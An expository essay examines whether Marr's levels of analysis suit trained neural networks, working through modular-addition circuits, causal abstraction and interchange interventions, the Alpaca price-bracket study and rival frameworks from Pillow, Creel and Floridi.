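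In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues describe the approximate theorem as a computational-level solution in Marr's sense, while also calling it an abstract algorithm. It fits better at the algorithmic level. They summarize Marr's computational level as what problem is solved and his algorithmic level as how it is solved, and narrowing down the answer with groups is a way of solving the problem. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more computes the same function without using any groups. A computational-level account should fit both that program and the network, but the theorem fits only the network.

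McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm with breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbors of the starting point, then all of their neighbors, and so on. Programmers can store the list of points left to visit in different ways and still be using the same method. The comparison is good, but breadth-first search is itself a method, so it belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. The theorem about how many frequencies a network needs is closer to his computational level because, like Ullman's proof that three views of four points are enough to recover a shape, it shows that certain information is enough to determine the answer. The researchers also say they used Marr's levels only in retrospect, not in their main analysis, so little in their argument depends on the label.

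McClamrock's suggestion that a system can have several algorithmic levels fits this case better than a choice between two. A network can be described as narrowing down the answer with groups or, in more detail, as adding angles or finding halfway points. Even the Clock has more than one description. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it conceptually as representing numbers as rotations and combining them, which it does using sines and cosines. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed description, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite pairs. The abstract description is more useful for judging whether findings about one network are likely to hold for others.

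Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, doubt that the more detailed difference is real. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks and examined the values that enter the neurons for a single frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the values formed the same disc of halfway points. In both, the strength of the neurons' response also depended on the difference between the inputs, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared hundreds of trained networks and found those with ordinary attention almost indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

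This is strong evidence that both kinds of network begin in much the same way. But Zhong and colleagues looked at the final scores, where their two networks clearly differed. They used a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the score for the right answer does not depend on the difference between the inputs. The Pizza network measured 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Networks that begin alike could still finish differently, so whether they follow one procedure or two still depends partly on how much detail the description should include.

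### What the learned algorithm adds to the matrices

A network with random weights also has matrices, but it would not have these dials. The dials also explain why Nanda and colleagues' network is right about pairs it never saw in training. It learned a position for each number rather than an answer for each pair, so 40 has the same position whatever number accompanies it. Anyone with the matrices can calculate the network's answer to a new pair, but the matrices alone give no reason to expect that answer to be correct. The account also predicts that if the network were damaged and only the 14 dial survived, its most likely mistakes would be answers 8 too high or 8 too low, because those score almost as well as the right one.

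The account also shows which weights matter and how. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a simpler network to add on a clock with 97 hours. Each of its 256 neurons has 291 weights, 97 for each of the two input numbers and 97 for the answer. In most neurons, all three sets of weights followed waves of the same frequency, although the input weights jumped between a high and a low value instead of varying smoothly. The phase, or starting point, of the answer wave in these neurons was almost exactly the sum of the phases of the two input waves. Swaroop reduced each neuron to four numbers, the frequency and the three phases. A network rebuilt from these numbers got 99.92% of the unseen pairs right, compared with 99.98% for the original. Silencing the neurons without clear waves had almost no effect on accuracy.

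Where a neuron's waves start therefore matters much more than their shape. With clean training data, smooth and square input waves worked about equally well. Nobody could have learned this by looking at the 291 weights one at a time. This finding also gives a concrete answer to Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about whether trained networks have shorter descriptions, at least for a network whose task has such a simple structure.

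Swaroop also trained networks on data in which up to 30% of the answers were wrong. At 30%, the networks got 0.40% of the unseen pairs right, less than the 1% or so expected from guessing. Versions rebuilt from the networks' frequencies and phases got 95.8% right. Swaroop concludes that the networks had already encoded much of the correct procedure while they were memorizing. But the rebuilt versions don't describe what the original networks do, since the originals fail on almost every unseen pair. The procedure researchers extract from the weights may differ from the one that produces the network's answers, so they have to show that the two are the same.

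Identifying the algorithm a network learned does not explain why training produced it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition, so it tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of how each neuron in a two-layer network acquires its frequency. The frequencies compete during training, and the winner depends on how large each one was at the start and how well its waves were aligned. Modular addition does not require the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the same competition happened there, those frequencies are partly a result of the network's random initial weights.

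Finding the learned algorithm also depends on analyzing the weights with a suitable transform, and researchers cannot tell from the weights which one to try. Networks trained to multiply on a clock seemed to need waves at every frequency, which suggested that they used a less orderly method than networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. With a transform designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies remained, and the analysis showed that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a 7-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat. Since 4 and 5 are the fourth and fifth powers, multiplying them means adding 4 and 5 to get the ninth power. The ninth power is the same as the third, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the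 same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7.

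## Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm

Marr described his levels as loosely coupled and left open how to check that a particular device runs a particular procedure. Matching outputs do not prove that it does, and neither does finding the procedure's intermediate values inside the device.

Causal abstraction is a stricter relation between two descriptions of the same system, and researchers have also used it to study weather patterns and brains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) apply it to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction*. They want explanations that are simpler than a description of the weights, at what they call Marr's algorithmic level, and a way to tell true explanations from "just-so" stories.

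### Swapping values between two runs

A proposed algorithm has variables and a rule for calculating each one. To test whether a network follows it, a researcher maps each intermediate variable to its own part of the network and then performs interchange interventions. In each one, she runs the network on one input, called the base, and stops partway. She replaces the values in one variable's part with the values that part has for another input, called the source, and lets the network finish. She then makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Under a given mapping, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such replacements always have matching effects.

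The six-weight network that computes |a − b| is small enough to test by hand. Its two neurons hold (3, 0) for the base input (7, 4) and (0, 7) for the source input (2, 9).

Algorithm A computes how far a exceeds b and how far b exceeds a, counting each excess as zero when there is none, and adds the two. The natural mapping gives each excess its own neuron. Swapping the first neuron leaves (0, 0), and both the network and A return 0. Swapping the second leaves (3, 7), and both return 10. No ordinary input could produce (3, 7), because a and b cannot each exceed the other, yet A still matches the network's output.

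Algorithm B computes one signed difference, a − b, and drops the sign at the end. The source input has a difference of −7, so B returns 7 when that value is swapped in. If the difference corresponds to both neurons together, the swap leaves them at (0, 7) and the network also returns 7. If it corresponds to the first neuron alone, the swap leaves them at (0, 0) and the network returns 0, which doesn't match B.

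Algorithm C stores only which number is larger, then goes back to the inputs and subtracts the other number from the one stored as larger. C gives the correct answer for every ordinary input. But if the source's "b is larger" replaces the base's "a is larger", C subtracts 7 from 4 and gives −3, while the network returns 7.

| Algorithm | What it keeps | Neurons swapped | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
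|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two one-sided excesses | First | 0 | 0 |
| A | Two one-sided excesses | Second | 10 | 10 |
| B | One signed difference | Both | 7 | 7 |
| B | One signed difference | First only | 7 | 0 |
| C | Which number is larger | Both | −3 | 7 |

A and B both pass, each under its own mapping. They are compatible because B is A with its two excesses merged into one number, so that (3, 0) becomes 3 and (0, 7) becomes −7. Geiger and colleagues show that every mapping of this kind breaks down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables, and treating several values of a variable as one. B is simpler than A but covers fewer experiments, since it does not predict what happens when someone changes only one neuron.

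The claim that a network follows an algorithm includes a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where in the network each variable is.

Swaps can also distinguish the two small networks, which no test on grocery prices could do. In the three-neuron network, (7, 4) produces (3, 7, 4) and (2, 9) produces (0, 2, 9), and the output is twice the first value minus the second plus the third. If this network followed A, then running it on (7, 4) and replacing the part that holds a's excess over b with its value from (2, 9) would give 0. There are six ways to choose that part and leave at least one neuron for the other excess. They give −3, 2, 8 or 13, never 0.

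### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use a graded score. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The two inputs (7, 4) and (2, 9) give four pairs of base and source, counting each input paired with itself. Algorithm B, mapped to the first neuron alone, matches the network for the two pairs in which nothing changes but not for the other two, so its IIA is 50%.

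The score depends on the inputs chosen. If a were never smaller than b in the test inputs, the second neuron would always hold zero, and the same faulty mapping would score 100%. A network can also score below 100% without making any mistakes on its task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but has an IIA of 81.25%. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 pairs of inputs, and in six of the 32 swaps the network's output differs from the algorithm's.

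IIA measures only outputs, so it can miss a bad mapping. An example uses a roundabout algorithm, D, which calculates the sum and the product of a and b, subtracts four times the product from the square of the sum, and takes the square root. For (7, 4), the sum is 11 and the product is 28, so D gives √(121 − 112) = 3. D always gives |a − b|, because (a + b)² − 4ab = (a − b)².

Suppose someone treats D's sum and product as a single variable and maps it to both neurons of the six-weight network. Every swap succeeds, because replacing all the intermediate values is the same as running the network on the source, so D's IIA is 100%. But the inputs (7, 4) and (8, 5) both set the neurons to (3, 0), although their sums are 11 and 13, so the neurons cannot represent the sum. The full definition in Geiger and colleagues rules D out, since one state of the neurons would have to stand for two different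 values.

Causal abstraction also sets no limit on how complicated an explanation may be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A matrix-by-matrix description of a network therefore passes the test perfectly. The test can show that an explanation is true of a network, but not that it is simple enough to be useful.

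### Price brackets in Alpaca

In a large network, a variable may be spread over thousands of neurons, so nobody can try every possible mapping. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a rotation instead. Rotating a layer's values gives new values, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. The researcher swaps some of the new values and rotates everything back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

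Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to answer yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise. For example, if the prices were $1.30 and $8.55, the correct answer was yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

They proposed four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

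| What the algorithm works out on the way | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the bracket, to compare the amount's distance from it with half the bracket's width | 0.70 |
| The bracket as a single unit | 0.72 |

Suppose the base prompt has the amount $3.50 and the bracket above, and the source prompt has the amount $2.00 and a bracket from $4.00 to $8.00. The amount is above the lower price in the base but not in the source. Swapping in the source's result for this comparison should therefore change Alpaca's answer from yes to no.

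With a random rotation, the algorithms that compare the amount with the prices scored about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60. Training the rotation therefore raised the scores of the comparison algorithms far more than those of the other two. In the successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the layer's values, so the swaps did not replace the whole layer, whereas swapping both neurons in the six-weight network does.

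Wu and colleagues then tested the mappings on questions not used to find them. A mapping trained with a bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that bracket and 0.95 on one from $2.51 to $5.51. Scores stayed at 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the question and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

For comparison, the method also found mappings for a randomly initialized model of the same design. These scored up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on the new questions.

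This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the lower price. It does not show that Alpaca uses only one of the four algorithms, since the best two overlap. Wu and colleagues say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one, and that a low score does not prove a structure is absent. Alpaca is also small and old by current standards.

### 45,543 interpretations of one network

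*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations can pass such tests, using networks small enough to make this possible. The main example has two intermediate layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One way is to check for "a and not b" and for "b and not a", then check whether either holds. The six-weight network does this when its inputs are zeros and ones. Another way is to check whether at least one input is 1 and rule out the case where both are. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could carry out.

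They followed two strategies that interpretability researchers use. In one, they looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that give the right answers without the rest, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for logical operations that matched what each neuron in a circuit does, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the other, they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for parts of the network that might implement it. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each.

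Most of these explanations are incompatible. Méloux and colleagues count two as incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A and B would be a poor example of incompatible explanations because B is a coarser version of A.

XOR is an extreme case because its four possible inputs offer few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as operations were added, up to four. Larger networks had more explanations. As the intermediate layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700.

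Language models are much larger and do far more, so it is hard to extrapolate from these results to them. One further test suggests the problem is not confined to toy tasks. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. But those layers were again only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about large models.

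### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues counted mappings between variables and groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed mappings to transform a layer's values in any reversible way. They proved that, under five conditions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, when the values swapped in come from runs on other inputs.

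The conditions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different values in every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's values must produce that answer. The network must solve the task and have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

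The proof relies on the fact that a layer's values identify the input. A mapping can rewrite those values so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own copy of the identifying information, which is enough to calculate what the variable should be. Swapping one variable's copy for a copy from a different input creates a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The mapping has to translate this combination back into neuron values before the network can finish. Ordinary runs don't determine what those values should be, so the proof uses a mapping that gives values leading the network to the algorithm's answer.

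The theorem concerns networks that choose from a set of answers, but the trick also works on the three-neuron network. A test of algorithm D might use (7, 4) as the base and (2, 5) as the source. If we keep the base's sum of 11 but replace its product of 28 with the source's product of 10, D gives the square root of 121 − 40, which is 9. A mapping can translate this combination into the neuron values (8, 10, 3), which no input produces. The network then returns 16 − 10 + 3 = 9. D passes even though the network never multiplies its inputs together, because the mapping does all of D's arithmetic and computes neuron values that give the right output.

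The six-weight network does not meet the conditions, because (7, 4) and (8, 5) produce the same values in its neurons but have different sums. No mapping from those values can recover the sum.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such mappings in practice. They used sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and Kristi gives it to the other, so the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the right one. They used a reversible neural network as the mapping and applied it to Pythia language models of several sizes.

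The mappings reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models, which cannot do the task. With the most complex mapping, the 410-million-parameter model scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although it began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings, such as rotations, came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

An earlier finding about where a network keeps its variables also disappeared with more powerful mappings. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear mappings worked well in the first layers and much worse in the third. With a more complex mapping, two of the three proposed algorithms fit nearly perfectly in every layer.

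### Ruling explanations out

One response is to allow only simple mappings, because a high score is stronger evidence about the network when the mapping can do little arithmetic of its own. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

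*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers find linear mappings too permissive and others find them too restrictive. Small networks that repeat sequences can store them in a clearly non-linear form, so a search limited to linear mappings would miss real variables in them. The paper reports no known example of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

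Linear mappings can also make an algorithm fit a network that does not obviously follow it. Algorithm A failed on the three-neuron network when each excess needed its own neurons. A linear mapping can instead take the first neuron's value as a's excess over b, and the first value minus the second plus the third as b's excess over a. For inputs of zero or more, these equal A's two excesses exactly, and their sum is the network's output. If the second neuron's value stays fixed, the swaps that failed before now give 0 and 10, so A passes. A pure rotation cannot do this, because it keeps the new quantities at right angles to one another. However, no neuron holds b's excess over a, which exists only as a combination that the mapping picked out.

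*Parasite Features* (2026) finds a similar problem in trained models. A linear mapping can link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher proposed. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible mapping, but adding another linear step made spurious results more likely.

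Other levels of analysis can rule out explanations that score well. Vilas and colleagues built a framework on Marr's levels that requires explanations to hold at several levels, and Méloux and colleagues see it as a promising way to deal with their results. Algorithm D shows how this might work. It needs to multiply a by b, but the three-neuron network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, so reading the weights is enough to reject D, whatever its IIA. Similarly, the case for the dials in modular addition was strong because several kinds of evidence agreed.

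An explanation should also hold for inputs that were not used to find it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, and that such explanations must be falsifiable. Testing on new inputs is an obvious way to expose a false explanation. In the price experiment, the random model's mappings failed on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues' mappings scored low on names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

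Testing a mapping on new questions is probably the most useful safeguard for large models, because people can write new questions even though they can't list every mapping. It catches mappings that have memorized their examples, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both generalize, as A and B do for the six-weight network.

### More than one right answer

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so.

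A how-question can therefore have several correct answers. An engineer can use B to find out what the six-weight network passes on to its output, but she needs A to find out what happens when one neuron fails. D always gives the right output, but it is not a correct answer to the how-question because the network doesn't keep the sum and product that D needs.

When two explanations imply different results for an intervention, researchers can carry it out to test them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as one of non-identifiability, which means that several settings of a model fit the data equally well. It shows that in one case of circuit discovery, adding interventions on single components leaves only one answer. Similarly, in the six-weight network, swapping both neurons at once cannot distinguish A from D, but swapping one at a time gives the outputs 0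 and 10 that A requires. In a model with billions of weights, the difficulty is choosing which swaps to try.

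## Whether Marr's levels suit systems shaped by training

Interchange interventions test whether a network follows an algorithm that someone has already written down. This works for networks that compute absolute differences or do clock arithmetic, but some networks may follow no procedure short enough to write down. Marr raised the same possibility about brains and the computer programs of his day, five years before *Vision* appeared.

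### Protein folding and balloons

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished problems by the kind of theory they have. A problem has a Type 1 theory if people can say what to compute, and why, without choosing an algorithm, as with the Fourier transform. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it together and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

Marr's example of Type 2 was protein folding. As a chain of amino acids moves about in fluid, only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory must leave some interactions out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. In 1977, the most promising studies simulated the chain in detail until it settled. Biologists can now predict a protein's final shape with AlphaFold, a trained neural network, but it does not give them a short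 theory of folding.

A language model seems to need a Type 2 theory. Marr suspected that even grammar might need one. Speakers have to turn thoughts, which are not sequences, into strings of words, and the rules of English may be a collection of useful conventions for doing so, with no deep principle behind them. Much of what a model has to learn is even less orderly. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in one famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a theory that could replace the model would have to list them.

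But predicting text involves many problems, and they need not all have the same kind of theory. Marr saw the two types as ends of a spectrum and expected a single ability such as vision to include problems of both. Researchers found a short procedure for continuing a repeated passage, called the induction circuit. The procedure that Vilas and colleagues proposed for recalling capitals also takes only a few lines, but the list of countries and capitals it uses can't be shortened. A model could therefore use a short procedure to recall facts that can't be compressed.

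Marr's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 applies to problems, not to the systems that solve them. Addition has a clean Type 1 theory, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes that nobody could have derived from that theory. Someone who calls a network "Type 2" may mean that its task has no short theory, which is a difficulty at the computational level, or that its method has no short description, which is a difficulty at the algorithmic level.

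Failing to find a short theory does not show that none exists. Marr warned that the many minor decisions in a large program can hide the important ones. Similarly, researchers could not see the orderly method used by networks trained on modular multiplication until they chose a suitable transform.

Marr also saw the opposite risk, that a neat theory could be wrong. The vision scientist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance if they differ in simple statistics, such as how the brightness of one point relates to that of another nearby. This fit much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in this way and still look the same. Marr concluded that a theory can usually predict correctly and still misdescribe the process. Similarly, an algorithm that matches a network's outputs can mislead researchers about how the network computes them.

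Marr judged many AI programs of his day harshly because they had little theory behind them and also performed badly. He wrote that a Type 2 theory may have no virtue except that it works, so it is interesting only if it does. Today's language models easily meet that condition. He added that even a Type 2 solution can teach researchers something more general, because the machine that runs the processes also shapes them. Someone who finds no theory of English in a transformer can still learn which computations attention makes easy, such as multiplying values from two different inputs.

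### A recipe of a few pages

Given the lack of short descriptions, Lillicrap and Kording would instead explain how a network came about and give up, at least for now, on explaining the trained network. The papers that introduced AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, name the data sources and describe the architecture, loss and learning rule in a few equations and recipes. A reader can use these to reproduce the system, change it and apply the idea elsewhere. Someone with only the trained weights and no idea how training worked could do little beyond the original task.

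Lillicrap and Kording extend this argument to brains. Human DNA can hold at most about six billion bits, much of it redundant, so the rules for how a brain develops and learns must be fairly compact, even if its memories are not. They suggest that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) matches each ingredient of training to a question. The architecture corresponds to what built-in structure contributes, since limiting the connections makes some functions easier to learn than others. The dataset corresponds to what experience contributes, the objective to why units respond to particular things, and the learning rule to how a system adjusts its representations. Researchers can answer these questions by changing one ingredient and keeping the rest the same. For example, to find out why a tank detector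 relies on the sky, they could photograph both armies in both kinds of weather and retrain it. If it then relied on the turrets, the original photographs had caused it to rely on the sky.

The researchers could not have learned this from the matrices, but they also cannot tell from the recipe alone what kind of detector they have. The same architecture, objective, learning rule and 200 photographs could produce a network that responds to turrets or one that responds to the sky, depending only on the random starting weights. If the researchers also recorded the starting weights and the order of the photographs, the record would determine the result, but they would have to repeat the training to find out what it was. A complete record of training therefore has the same weakness as a complete list of weights, because people can only use it to run a simulation.

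Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They say a useful one would let programmers write a strong image classifier or Go player without training it. Swaroop's clock-arithmetic network, rebuilt from four numbers per neuron, comes close to this for one small task, but those numbers came from a trained network, and nobody has done the same for Go.

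Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, tried to add training to the framework he had developed with Marr. He put learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. He reasoned that engineers who know how to train a machine to recognize objects can reproduce that ability without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up using. Similarly, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand any particular one.

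Poggio thought that scientists' idea of understanding changes over time. Biologists were once satisfied to find the gene responsible for a disease, but now they want to know the network of chemical reactions it belongs to. He still believed that full understanding requires every level. His case for learning did not depend on the success of deep learning, which he dismissed in the same paper as probably "just a distraction".

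To show what a theory of learning can explain, he estimated how many distinguishable images one object can produce. Changes of position produce more than 1,000, rotations in depth multiply that by 1,000, and rotations in the image plane and changes of size each multiply it by ten. The total is at least 100 million images, whereas people can probably distinguish no more than 1,000 types of dog. A visual system therefore gains much more by learning to ignore viewpoint than by learning to ignore breed. With a representation that does not change with viewpoint, one example might be enough to learn a face.

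This is a theory of learning, but it has the form of Marr's computational level, since it covers what a learner should compute and why. Poggio printed related objections from two colleagues at the end of his paper. Keith Nishihara proposed that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and so belongs alongside vision rather than at a level above it. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution isn't just one kind of learning algorithm. He also doubted that a "learning" level could give a complete description of a complex system, as the other levels can.

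Nishihara's arrangement fits trained networks well, and Hamrick and Mohamed had already analyzed a training method in this way. For Nanda and colleagues' clock-arithmetic network, it looks like this:

| Level | The trained network | Its training |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adding two numbers on a 113-hour clock | Finding weights that give a low loss on 30% of the pairs |
| Algorithmic | Turning numbers into positions on five dials and combining them | Calculating how the loss responds to each weight, then adjusting the weights |
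| Implementational | Chips that run the forward pass | Chips that also run backpropagation |

The trained weights connect the two columns, because training produces them and the trained network computes with them. Why the network has a dial with a frequency of 14 is a question for the training column, where one answer is the competition between frequencies. People can therefore use Marr's scheme to answer questions about training, but only if they treat training as a second system to explain.

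Zednik separates the learned algorithm from the training algorithm, which keeps how-questions clear. An engineer who asks how the category "foolhardy" leads to a score of 0.794 needs an explanation of the learned algorithm, not of backpropagation. But none of his four questions covers why training produced that category rather than another. Poggio's list has a place for this question, but it puts learning on a level above the others, which encourages people to stop at explanations of learning.

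According to CBMM's description of a recent interview, *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, Poggio now sees AI as somewhere between engineering and theory. He compares it to the period between Volta's invention of the battery and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

### How long should a model think?

Neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, and Ku and colleagues point out that the boundary between computation and algorithm is also becoming less clear. They describe resource-rational analysis, a method for working out what a rational agent would do with limited computational resources.

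Reasoning models face this problem whenever they decide how much to write before answering. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and every 100 tokens of reasoning cost one cent. The model has a 50% chance of being right with no reasoning, 70% after 100 tokens, 85% after 200 and 90% after 300. The first 100 tokens add 2 cents of expected value and the next 100 add 1.5, but the third 100 add only half a cent, so the model should stop after 200. Because its ideal behavior depends on how much its procedure costs, nobody can say what the model should compute without knowing something about how it computes.

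Ku and colleagues also mention a 2010 argument by McClelland and others that many aspects of human behavior may have no functional explanation. Trained networks have features like this too. For example, the only explanation for the frequencies of the clock-arithmetic network's dials may be the history of its training. It still makes sense to ask what purpose a network's function serves, because the network as a whole adds correctly, and there is a reason for it to use several dials.

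The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow once taught Marr's levels enthusiastically but now thinks neuroscience should stop using them as its default framework. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) objects first to Marr's preference for the computational level. He grants that starting with theory has worked for fairly simple problems. For example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948 that the brain locates sounds by delaying the signals from the two ears by different amounts and detecting which delays make them coincide. Biologists found evidence of such circuits only much later. But Marr's own theory of vision, including the zero-crossings, turned out to be a dead end for computer vision, and networks trained on large datasets overtook it. Neuroscientists also discovered grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, without a theory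 to guide the search.

Research on trained networks gives good evidence against Marr's view that people should start with what a system computes and why. Nanda and colleagues knew from the start that their network did modular addition, but they had to examine its weights to find that it added by rotating around a circle. McCoy and colleagues, however, predicted GPT-4's mistakes from its training objective without seeing any weights. Researchers can start with either the computation or the weights, but they still need to study the other.

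Pillow's second criticism is that Marr separated the levels too sharply. The separation works for ordinary computers, where we can define the problem of sorting a list and compare algorithms for it without mentioning a chip. But in a neural network, the architecture and learning rule often determine what the network can compute. For example, when the forty-neuron network had too many absolute values to compute, its neurons had to share the work, so the limited number of neurons changed the algorithm. Anyone explaining such a network has to consider the levels together, but can still distinguish what it computes from how it does so.

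Pillow's last criticism is that the levels don't classify research usefully. For example, some researchers place recurrent neural networks, which pass information from one step to the next, at the computational level, but Pillow thinks one could argue for any of the three, depending on how one frames the problem. He is right that a network doesn't belong to any one level, and neither does a matrix-by-matrix description. But once people say what they want explained, they can agree on which of Marr's questions they are asking.

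Pillow prefers to divide models into descriptive ones, which capture the patterns in a dataset, and normative ones, which are meant to do something as well as possible. This division is useful because it considers what a scientist built the model for, which Marr's scheme leaves out. It has no separate category for a matrix-by-matrix description. The same recurrent network could be descriptive if researchers fitted it to brain recordings and normative if they trained it to perform a task, and nobody could tell which from its matrices.

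### Code, runs and observables

At the Large Hadron Collider, software has to discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. A proposal to let neural networks choose which collisions to keep alarmed some physicists, because they would not be able to reconstruct why the networks kept some and not others. Creel uses this case in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* to introduce three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data involved.

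The closest thing a trained network has to code is its matrices and the formulas that use them. But Creel stresses that structural transparency requires understanding how code produces its result, as well as reading it. By her standard, a matrix-by-matrix description provides the material for structural transparency but not the understanding. It also does not reveal the learned algorithm or describe particular runs.

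Creel's notion of run transparency is the most useful addition to Marr's scheme. Marr's implementational level covers how a kind of machine carries out an algorithm, but not what one machine did on a particular occasion. A company that wants to know why its language model gave a customer a different answer than it gave the day before needs a record of that run, including the number format and batch size. Creel's scheme can also accommodate training, since she notes that a machine-learning system has both a learning algorithm and a learned one.

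She compares functional transparency to Marr's algorithmic level and run transparency to his implementational level, but none of her three kinds of transparency corresponds to his computational level, so they do not cover his question about the environment. A general with full transparency in her sense would know that his tank detector relied on the sky, but he would still have to find out that the sky does not indicate which army a tank belongs to.

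The philosopher Luciano Floridi's levels of abstraction are more flexible because there can be any number of them. Each is a set of observables, the features someone chooses to describe, with a statement of what values they can take and what they mean. A bank teller's observables might be the date format and the risk score, while an applicant's might be her income and the refusal. A matrix-by-matrix description is the level whose observables are the weights and intermediate values, so nobody has to decide whether it is an algorithm or an implementation.

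*Toward A Normative Account of Machine Learning Explanation Via Levels of Abstraction*, a thesis from Utrecht University, switches from Marr's levels to Floridi's to find criteria for comparing explanations. It also applies them to the responsibility gap, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for behavior that nobody chose. Marr's scheme has no question about responsibility, and Hamrick and Mohamed acknowledge that it leaves out the social role of computer systems more generally. Floridi's method is more flexible, but it has no fixed list of questions. A researcher who adopts Marr's levels and has only the weights knows that she still has to explain what the network is for, whereas under Floridi's method she has to work out from her own purposes whether she needs that explanation.

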